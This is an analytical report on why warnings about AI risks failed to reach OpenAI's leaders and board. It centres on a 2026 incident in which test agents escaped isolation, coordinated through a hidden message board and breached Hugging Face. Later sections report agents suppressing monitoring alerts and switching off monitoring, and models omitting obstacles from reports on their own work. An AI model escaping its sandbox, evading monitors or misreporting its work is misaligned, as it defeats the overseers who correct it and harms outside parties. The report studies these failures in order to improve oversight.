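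## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of 2026 and where the early warnings stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Most of what outsiders know about these warnings comes from OpenAI, which has published dates and technical details but little about who decided what.

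### From late May to 19 July

The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions from a person. In many of the training runs and tests, OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for each other, and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI did not say in the technical report it published on 26 August what the team did in response.

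On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' heavy activity then knocked out an internal service, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked. But the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Testing resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

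Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer who wanted to know whether its own data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, and at 17:37 responders began to stop the tests. On 20 July the two companies found they were investigating the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

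The table places each of these episodes among the five stages at which a warning can fail.

| Date | What people at OpenAI had noticed | What happened next | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about the messages | Sending or passing on |
| 27 June | The message board, after an alert | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | Acting, and then passing on |
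| 5 July | The takeover of an internal service | Leaders had it repaired without knowing about the messages, and testing resumed | Passing on |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, as far as is known | The break-in ran its course | Noticing |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials | Responders stopped the tests after five and a half hours | None, but it was too late for Hugging Face |

It is hard to tell where the late-May failure occurred because OpenAI has not said whether the team told anyone what it saw. If the team told no one, a duty to report might have helped. If it told a manager who did nothing, the company would need a way to check what managers do with reports.

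The on-call staff on 27 June knew more than anyone else involved. They decided, or helped decide, whether to stop the test, and they were also gatekeepers for everyone above them. Their conclusion that the test could go on seems to have been passed further up than their evidence, as March and Simon would have expected. It is not known whom they advised or what they wrote down.

On 5 July the leaders acted quickly after hearing that an attacker had taken over one service. Blocking the known weaknesses was a sensible fix for that problem, but a much poorer one if the agents had been teaching one another to get around restrictions, because agents that had done so once were likely to look for another way. Still, the on-call staff had known about the message board and seen no reason to stop, so the leaders might have reached the same view if they had known about it too.

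### Nobody barred the door

During these weeks, the people who had the information apparently had no rule requiring them to pass it on. No published account describes an aide keeping a warning from a leader, as Charteris did at Cambrai. OpenAI already had a general response plan for safety incidents, but it acknowledged in August that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Agents leaving notes for each other was hard to classify. It broke a restriction on the tests but was not obviously an attack, and the tests were supposed to make the models behave like hackers.

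People had also grown used to such behaviour. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites an anonymous employee who told TIME that models had broken out of their test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. This would fit Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. The article also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI often ran many tests at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data, which would fit Simon's shortage of attention.

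Better monitoring would have helped in July. OpenAI had tools that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. The company later estimated that the tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In May and June, however, people had already noticed the agents' messages, and another alert would have gone to staff who still had no clear instructions for handling it.

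### "Should" and "could"

OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", whereas the technical report the company published the same day states that they "could have".

"Should" implies that a person or procedure fell short, whereas "could" would be true even if everyone had acted reasonably on what they knew. The post later lists weak escalation among the causes of the incident. The difference in wording may be accidental, or it may reflect legal caution. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

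"Should" seems the better word for late May, because OpenAI had forbidden those agents to use the internet, so the team could see at the time that something had gone wrong. The advice of 27 June is harder to judge without knowing how many similar alerts the on-call staff had handled that month and how many had come to nothing.

### What outsiders have been able to check

OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) gives the company credit for this but criticises the terms. Three researchers had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries. For much of the analysis, they relied on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident.

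OpenAI also set the period the researchers could examine. Jackson and Ford give it as 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives it as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the sighting in late May and the response on 19 July, and Forlini's also excludes the advice of 27 June and the response of 5 July. The researchers were studying the models' conduct, so even a longer inquiry on the same terms might have revealed little about the conduct of OpenAI's staff.

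California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). An OpenAI spokesman told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

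Smalley also reports the state's claim that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, an on-call engineer who had seen dozens of harmless escapes would have had some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, while a leader who had seen the whole list might have concluded that the test environment did not work. GM's general counsel had no such overview of the airbag settlements.

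Several facts would settle much of the argument about who was responsible:

- whether the team in late May told anyone, and whom
- who had the authority to stop the test on 27 June
- who approved the restart on 7 July, and what that person had read
- whether any senior executive knew about the message board before 19 July

OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the working practices behind its response. The lawsuit may reveal more if it goes far enough for the state to obtain internal messages.

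### The new escalation protocol

In its technical report, OpenAI announced a protocol for misalignment, its term for models acting against their developers' intentions. The protocol is an addition to the existing response plan, which OpenAI says its safety advisers and a board committee help to oversee. The company described four parts, some of which it was still developing:

- Triggers based on severity define which behaviour staff must escalate and how they must respond at each level. The examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised communication between agents, and evasion of another company's security.
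- A set procedure covers how staff sort and escalate a concern, whether a monitoring tool or an employee raised it.
- The plan names the teams that must take part in the response, including security and safety staff.
- Decision rights settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders, and approve a restart.

The blog post added a time limit. When a monitoring tool flags a model's action as misaligned or dangerous, it pages researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes another 30-minute limit for the tools to issue the alert after detecting the activity, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. Constantin estimates that the monitoring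 requires about 20% more computing power.

Under the time limit, the test stops if nobody knows what is happening, so the burden of proof is on the people who want to continue. On the night before the Challenger launch, Lund felt that the burden was on those who wanted to stop.

### How the protocol would have changed the outcome

The 30-minute rule would have made the clearest difference on 19 July. If the alert had counted as severe, responders would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, but they only began stopping them at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, such as keys and credentials. An earlier pause might have prevented that, but it would have come six days too late to help Hugging Face.

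On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not honestly have called the alert false if "false" means that the activity never happened. Under that definition, they would have had to pause if somebody had graded the alert as severe, which the trigger for unauthorised communication between agents makes more likely. If responders can also call an alert false because the activity is real but looks harmless, the rule would have allowed the advice they gave.

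The time limit applies to alerts from a monitoring tool, so it would not have covered late May, when a team saw the activity itself. That case depends on whether employees recognise a trigger and on the procedure for concerns they raise. On 5 July the most useful part would have been the right to approve a restart, provided that the approver had to hear from every team with relevant information. A named approver who had read only the security team's account would probably still have approved the restart.

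Two people could still stop a warning under this protocol, the one who grades its severity and the responder who declares it false. Both will know that a pause delays testing. Suppose a company gets 20 severe alerts a month, one of them real, and responders can clear 15 of the 19 false ones in time. They then have to pause five activities, four of them unnecessarily. If each pause lasts half a day, the company loses two days of testing a month to false alarms, and somebody will eventually suggest grading alerts less strictly. The company could guard against this by having someone outside the testing teams review a sample of the alerts graded as minor or declared false.

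### Since August

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

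The new arrangements faced a test four days later, when a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and reached the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

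In late May, forbidden internet access had led to no known response, so this case is good evidence that staff had started to pass on and act on such warnings. But it is only one case, and it happened while state investigators and the press were watching the company. Business Today also reports that the training run continued while the team investigated, but not when it stopped, so it is unclear whether responders kept to the 30-minute limit.

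OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is less impressive than the September one because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching that kind of behaviour.

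On 28 September the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any training run of this kind on their most capable models. Such a document could help prevent a repeat of the 7 July mistake, because whoever approves a restart would have something to read besides the repair team's summary. It would have helped on 7 July only if its writers had known about the message board.

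By November OpenAI had automated part of the decision to stop a model. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, from the Russian news site The Insider, describes a central system called Control Room. Before a model produces an output, the software running it must get permission from Control Room, which refuses if the job has been stopped. A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds, and a monitoring model can issue one without waiting for a person. If Control Room breaks down, the most advanced research models cannot run until it recovers. OpenAI also checks for models running outside the system, which addresses a problem from July. It believed then that it had shut down a whole family of models, but found another version six days later. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from Japan's 日本時事新聞, reports that work now stops automatically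 if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

On-call engineers can no longer advise continuing the test when that one signal appears. As with CRITIC, though, somebody has to think of the signal beforehand, and nobody learns from an automatic stop what the agents were doing. OpenAI had already taken the affected service offline on 5 July, and the harm came from the decision to start again.

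The models themselves could also stop a warning sent through the automated route. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the attorney general, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A suppressed alert never starts the 30-minute clock, so OpenAI needs a separate check, which the agents cannot reach, that the monitors are still running.

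## How leaders and boards of AI developers come to miss warnings

Most of the known failures in the Hugging Face incident happened among on-call staff and the leaders of one response, but an older dispute at OpenAI concerns the top of the company. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four days later, after nearly all the staff had asked for his return, the company agreed to rehire him, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. If the board's account is right, Altman was the gatekeeper who kept the directors uninformed, even though they were supposed to oversee him.

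### What the directors say they were not told

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired Altman, gave her fullest early account on a podcast in May 2024. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes a transcript. Toner said the directors learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She said Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he described himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. According to Toner, he also gave them inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes. She said that in October 2023, after she had co-written a paper that seemed critical of OpenAI, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

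The ChatGPT launch is the best-known example but probably the least serious. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) describes the launch as relatively quiet. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the firing, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT used a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

The claim about safety processes matters more, because a director who misunderstands how a company checks its models can't judge how much to trust a reassuring report. Israel's leaders were in that position in 1973, when they wrongly believed Zeira's listening devices were switched on.

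Toner called the chief executive the board's "main conduit to the company". But Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were also directors, so "the board" in her account means the outside directors. Any of the three could presumably have told them about the launch. If none of them did, OpenAI probably had no routine for telling outside directors about new products, and a more candid chief executive would have fixed only part of the problem.

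### The law firm's review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board, and that the directors had not fired him over product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they had acted within their powers, but quickly and without holding a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

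Taylor, by then the board's chair, cited these findings in his reply to Toner's podcast but did not address her specific claims. In *The Economist*, he and Summers added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" during six months of almost daily contact.

The review and Toner's account contradict each other less than this exchange suggests. Toner complained mainly about candour, and WilmerHale found a loss of trust. The firm also concluded that the old board's public statement gave its real reasons. This confirms that the directors thought Altman had not been candid, but the published summary leaves open whether they were right. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, criticised OpenAI for not releasing the full report.

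Taylor and Summers's good impression of Altman is some evidence in his favour, but it is limited because directors can't know how much they haven't been told.

### Testimony under oath

More evidence came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor. Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026.

Toner testified again that the board had learned of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling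 us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Two witnesses testified about the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that was supposed to review models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, said that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the group had evaluated it. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to get used to following its own rules while the stakes were low. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) calls the release one of the red flags that led to Altman's firing. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from the group's review (Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

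Altman disputed this picture of him, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). The case was about OpenAI's obligations to its founding mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told his directors.

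Several of these witnesses had reasons to be unfriendly. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats, Murati had founded another AI company, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Murati's evidence is the hardest to attribute to a grudge, because she also testified that in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a better justification for removing him.

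### A route around the chief executive

The outside directors needed a direct channel to executives to learn more than Altman told them, and they got one late. Toner said that in October 2023 two executives described their experiences with Altman, which they had not felt comfortable doing before. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)).

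In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had sent it only to the outside directors, in a disappearing email. He left Altman out because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

This channel also relied largely on one person. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences the document described, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The document also covered the disputed safety review. Sutskever said he had believed at the time that he knew what had happened, but he had heard about it only from Murati and still did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had learned nothing since that changed his view of the matter, but he had come to think of second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

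Murati may have been right about all of it, but the directors could not be sure, because much of their written evidence had passed through one executive. Interviewing more people would have improved their evidence but made a leak more likely. Toner said that the directors told almost nobody because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine them if he found out.

Directors who talk regularly with staff below the chief executive avoid much of this dilemma. In an ordinary month, they can ask whether a model went through its safety review, and nobody will take the question as the start of an attempt to remove the chief executive.

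### Warnings that reached OpenAI's executives

By 2026, people inside OpenAI were complaining that executives heard warnings and rejected them. The release schedule had taken priority over the two employees' emails about test monitoring. Two employees told the New York Times, in a report of 29 September 2026 carried by DT Next, that other workers had raised similar concerns for months and that executives had brushed them aside or acted too slowly.

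According to employees, Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Altman is not closely involved in security. Chief executives have to delegate, but this means that people with authority over security can fully hear a warning and properly reject it without Altman ever learning of it. The Times did not name the executives who answered the emails, so it is unclear whether that happened here.

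The report also describes a delayed warning from outside the company. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. They reported it through OpenAI's official bug bounty programme, where it stalled. It reached the right engineers only after one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company. All of them were responsive, so the weak point was the official route, and a researcher without friends at OpenAI would have had to keep waiting.

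Another security company, Hacktron, told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. An apology helps, but employees who saw the first message may still hesitate to report flaws they find themselves.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company acted immediately on the flaws outsiders reported, though it recognised "a need to move faster". The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and its sources inside the company were anonymous, but its reporters saw the messages themselves, which is better evidence than recollections of them.

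The same report describes a warning that worked. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. By then the Hugging Face breach had made such concerns much riskier to ignore, so the decision is only weak evidence of how executives would have treated the same warning in the spring.

### Staff go outside the formal routes

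In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". An Anthropic employee told colleagues in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", according to another New York Times report, carried by the Irish Times. Workers at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed the posts in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some urged top executives to pause development.

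That week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold their companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use the leverage that staying gave them.

Their main message was that AI was moving too fast, and their leaders had heard it before. Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for regulation. Executives also had reasons to carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, and the executives feared that an agreement among competitors to slow down might raise antitrust concerns.

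Public pressure could affect those reasons in a way that another internal email could not. Within days of Coxon's posts, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. Coxon's resignation doesn't fully explain these responses, because concern had been growing since July.

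Informal routes have weaknesses too. When forty people in a group chat share a concern, each may assume that someone else has told management. Open letters can be overlooked when there are many of them, and some workers joked that they had lost count of how many they had signed. A chief executive who has read nine letters about the pace of AI might skim the tenth, even if it describes a specific test result that she has never seen.

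On 24 November, Axios reported on fears about companies' unreleased models. Outsiders usually can't examine these models, so warnings about them have to come from people inside the company, who may be unsure whether the law protects them if they speak.

### Which causes are documented

People who study or work at AI companies have proposed several reasons why leaders miss warnings. The evidence is uneven, and it is usually easier to prove that a condition existed than that it kept a warning from reaching leaders.

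| Possible cause | Documented | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Release deadlines | OpenAI executives gave the schedule as their reason for pressing on with tests | With more time, they would have added the monitoring |
| Too much test output | OpenAI later found unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time | More human readers would have caught it |
| A single route upward | OpenAI's outside directors relied mainly on the chief executive in 2023 | Staff at some developers can reach leaders only through one safety lead |
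| Secrecy between teams | OpenAI restricted who could discuss some projects | The restrictions stopped a particular warning |
| Equity and exit agreements | Departing OpenAI staff risked their equity if they criticised the company | Current staff kept quiet with their managers because of money |
| AI summaries | Models leave out caveats and obstacles in tests | An executive has missed a warning because of one |

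Release deadlines are the best-supported explanation, because the people who made the decision gave the deadline as their reason. Deadline pressure also existed before 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. Jan Leike, who had co-led one of the company's safety teams, wrote when he left that year that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products" (Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*).

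A deadline can also prevent anyone from noticing a danger. In the invented company, the model switched off its log in 2% of test runs. With 200 runs, the chance of seeing this at least once is about 98%. If the release date had left time for only 50 runs, there would have been a 36% chance that the engineer saw nothing and had no warning to send.

Running more tests can make warnings easier to miss, because people have more output to read. Reading ten thousand runs a week, at three minutes each, would take 500 hours, which is full-time work for more than twelve people. OpenAI employees had already told Reuters that they sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. More readers might still have missed the unauthorised internet access, because a tired person on their two-hundredth transcript of the day misses things.

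The public record gives less support to the idea that a single safety lead is the only route to the top. The two employees in the Times report wrote straight to top executives, and so did some of the staff who wanted a pause. OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024, including Campbell's, which left fewer people whose job was to raise long-term risks. A single safety lead could still be a serious bottleneck in a smaller company, or in one that follows the chain of command more strictly. The clearest documented case of a single route is one level higher, between the chief executive and the outside directors.

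Secrecy could also cause warnings to be missed. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Such rules protect secrets from thieves and competitors, but they could also keep a team that has seen a strange behaviour from learning that another team has seen it too. The leaders of OpenAI's July response did not know about the agents' message board, but the company has not attributed that to secrecy, and ordinary specialisation would explain it just as well.

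### Money and silence

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, gave up his equity to avoid being bound. Fortune (2024) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, as saying of the clause, "I did not know this was happening and I should have". If that is accurate, he had missed something important in his own company's standard paperwork. Transformer refers to reports that OpenAI executives did know about the restrictive documents. If so, somebody below him may have decided that he did not need to hear about them.

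These agreements bound people who had left, so they can't directly explain why a current employee would hide a test result from a manager. They affected the last resort, which is to resign and speak out. An executive who rejects a warning has less to fear if the person who sent it can't afford to talk about it after leaving.

Shares could also silence current staff, particularly before a public offering that might make them rich. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is evidence against a strong version of this theory. In September 2026, while the company was preparing to sell shares, he wrote publicly that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. But staff who stay silent can't be counted, and Hubinger's example doesn't show whether any colleague found a smaller, more embarrassing problem and decided to wait until after the offering.

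Toner said so many employees backed Altman's return in 2023 because they had come to believe the company would be destroyed without him. She said some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares, while others loved their teams or cared about the work. She also said employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and feared what might happen to them if they opposed him. This is her account of other people's motives, and it does not show how much each one mattered.

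### AI assistants between staff and executives

If people can't read all the test output, an AI model will have to read some of it, and the same is true of an executive's inbox. An AI assistant that condenses forty memos into one page is a gatekeeper in the same sense as a chief of staff. No public inquiry has yet traced a missed warning at an AI developer to such a summary, so this cause remains a conjecture, though there is some evidence about how the summaries go wrong.

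When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Because the models were reporting on their own work, the finding is most relevant to the bottom of the reporting chain. An agent there might run a safety test, fail to open one of the files and report that the test is complete, leaving everyone above it to rely on an incomplete result.

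*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. The models often dropped details that limited a finding, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly. Asking the models for accuracy did not solve the problem. Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the rate is out of date, but OpenAI's finding suggests that newer models do not always omit less.

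This kind of error removes doubt from both good and bad news, as March and Simon would have predicted. "We saw no tampering in 200 runs" becomes "the model does not tamper with its logs". "The model turned off its log in four runs, and we don't know why" becomes "the model turns off its logs", which is more alarming than the evidence justifies. An executive who has received several overstated warnings like this might reasonably start to ignore them.

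An executive could be worse informed by an AI assistant that is more accurate than a human aide if she trusts it enough to check fewer original reports. Suppose the aide leaves the crucial line out of 20% of summaries, and the executive, who knows this, opens half of the originals. She misses the line 10% of the time. If the assistant leaves it out of only 12% of summaries but she opens just one original in ten, she misses it 10.8% of the time.

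Direct channels may also lose some of their value when leaders use the same AI model to screen their messages. If the chief executive and a board member have different aides who each independently miss 12% of warnings, both will miss a given warning about 1.4% of the time. If they use the same model with the same instructions, that figure could be close to 12%, even though the warning reached them by separate routes.

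A company can test an AI assistant far more thoroughly than a chief of staff. It can insert known warnings into a thousand old reports, count how many appear in the assistant's summaries, then change the instructions and try again. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced omissions by its new models. An assistant also has no bonus that depends on the release date, and it can attach the original text to every line of a summary with almost no extra work.

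Summaries of reports about AI models need more care than most, because the assistant may be the model under discussion or a close relative of it. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face incident had to rely for much of their analysis on an OpenAI model that had taken part in it. A developer could use another company's model, but would then have to show its most sensitive test results to a competitor's system. It would be simpler to have the assistant copy the original author's recommendation word for word. In the invented company, the chief executive would then have read that the release should wait until somebody could explain the four runs.

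## Internal reporting channels and safety officers at AI developers

If the engineer in the invented company suspected that her manager had softened her warning, she would need another way to reach somebody who could stop the release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for this kind of reporting channel. At each company, an office reads the reports first and influences how far up they go, so these channels also have gatekeepers.

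### OpenAI's Compliance team

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, separates misconduct, such as fraud, harassment and leaks, from "AI safety concerns", which it defines as any good-faith belief that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns in the ordinary course of work first. But anyone can take one to the Compliance team at any time, or report it anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the same team manages.

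Compliance reviews the concern with people who know the subject. If it concludes that the appropriate people are already making the decision, the review ends. Otherwise it may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Leadership can reject the advisory group's advice, but OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* gives the committee the power to delay a release until the company has dealt with a safety concern. The committee's chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, so the directors could compare a concern that arrived through Compliance with what the leaders told them.

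The review is meant to establish whether the right people are deciding "based on sufficient information". This test works well when a warning has been blocked. In the hypothetical case, the chief executive had read only "one open item on logging", so a Compliance officer who asked to see her briefing should escalate the matter. The test is less useful when leaders have heard a warning and rejected it. The OpenAI executives who answered two employees' emails about test monitoring had read the warning and chosen to carry on, so Compliance could have closed that case without judging whether they were right.

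OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. The policy's section on safety concerns has no such deadlines, and OpenAI promises only that Compliance will follow up and tell the reporter when the review is over. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary review by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), lists the deadlines among three major improvements but doesn't mention that they don't apply to safety concerns. Even a 30-day deadline would have been too long for the engineer, who had two weeks before the release.

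The line between misconduct and a safety concern is also hard to apply for someone raising a concern. An intentional breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies counts as misconduct, but "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" counts as a safety concern. Someone who sees a model released without its safety review usually can't tell whether anybody skipped the review on purpose, yet that may determine whether her report gets an investigation with a deadline or an informal review without one.

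AIWI found that OpenAI's new policy at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But it found no right of appeal, no direct path to the board committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome of their report, and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may offer some of these in practice without having written them down.

The review also depends on which experts Compliance can call on. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* cites a Financial Times report that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave its subjects to senior staff on other teams. The head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had also left. If an expert's own team made the disputed decision, Compliance would need to find someone else to judge it.

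### Three dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

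OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers had addressed an open letter to board members, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. They had already lost their jobs by then, so the letter does not show whether internal reporting works.

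OpenAI's rules do not clearly cover the dispute. The company promises not to retaliate against people who raise concerns internally or take them to a public authority, such as a regulator or Congress. An outside research group is not a public authority, and giving confidential information to third parties without permission counts as misconduct. On the web page introducing its *Raising Concerns Policy*, the company distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Any company needs such a distinction, but a researcher whose job includes working with outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart.

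Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to judge the dismissals. The researchers warned that their former colleagues would become more reluctant to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to fire the researchers, because most of those colleagues presumably can't see the evidence either.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. Under the July 2026 version, they can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The choice is important because the officer also approves decisions to develop and release models, so a complaint that a release broke the policy would otherwise go first to someone who had approved it.

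The board receives a quarterly update on all these reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If the company substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. An executive therefore can't permanently keep a report from the board without breaking the policy, but can still delay it or describe it blandly. If a report arrives at a random point in the quarter, the next update is about six and a half weeks away on average.

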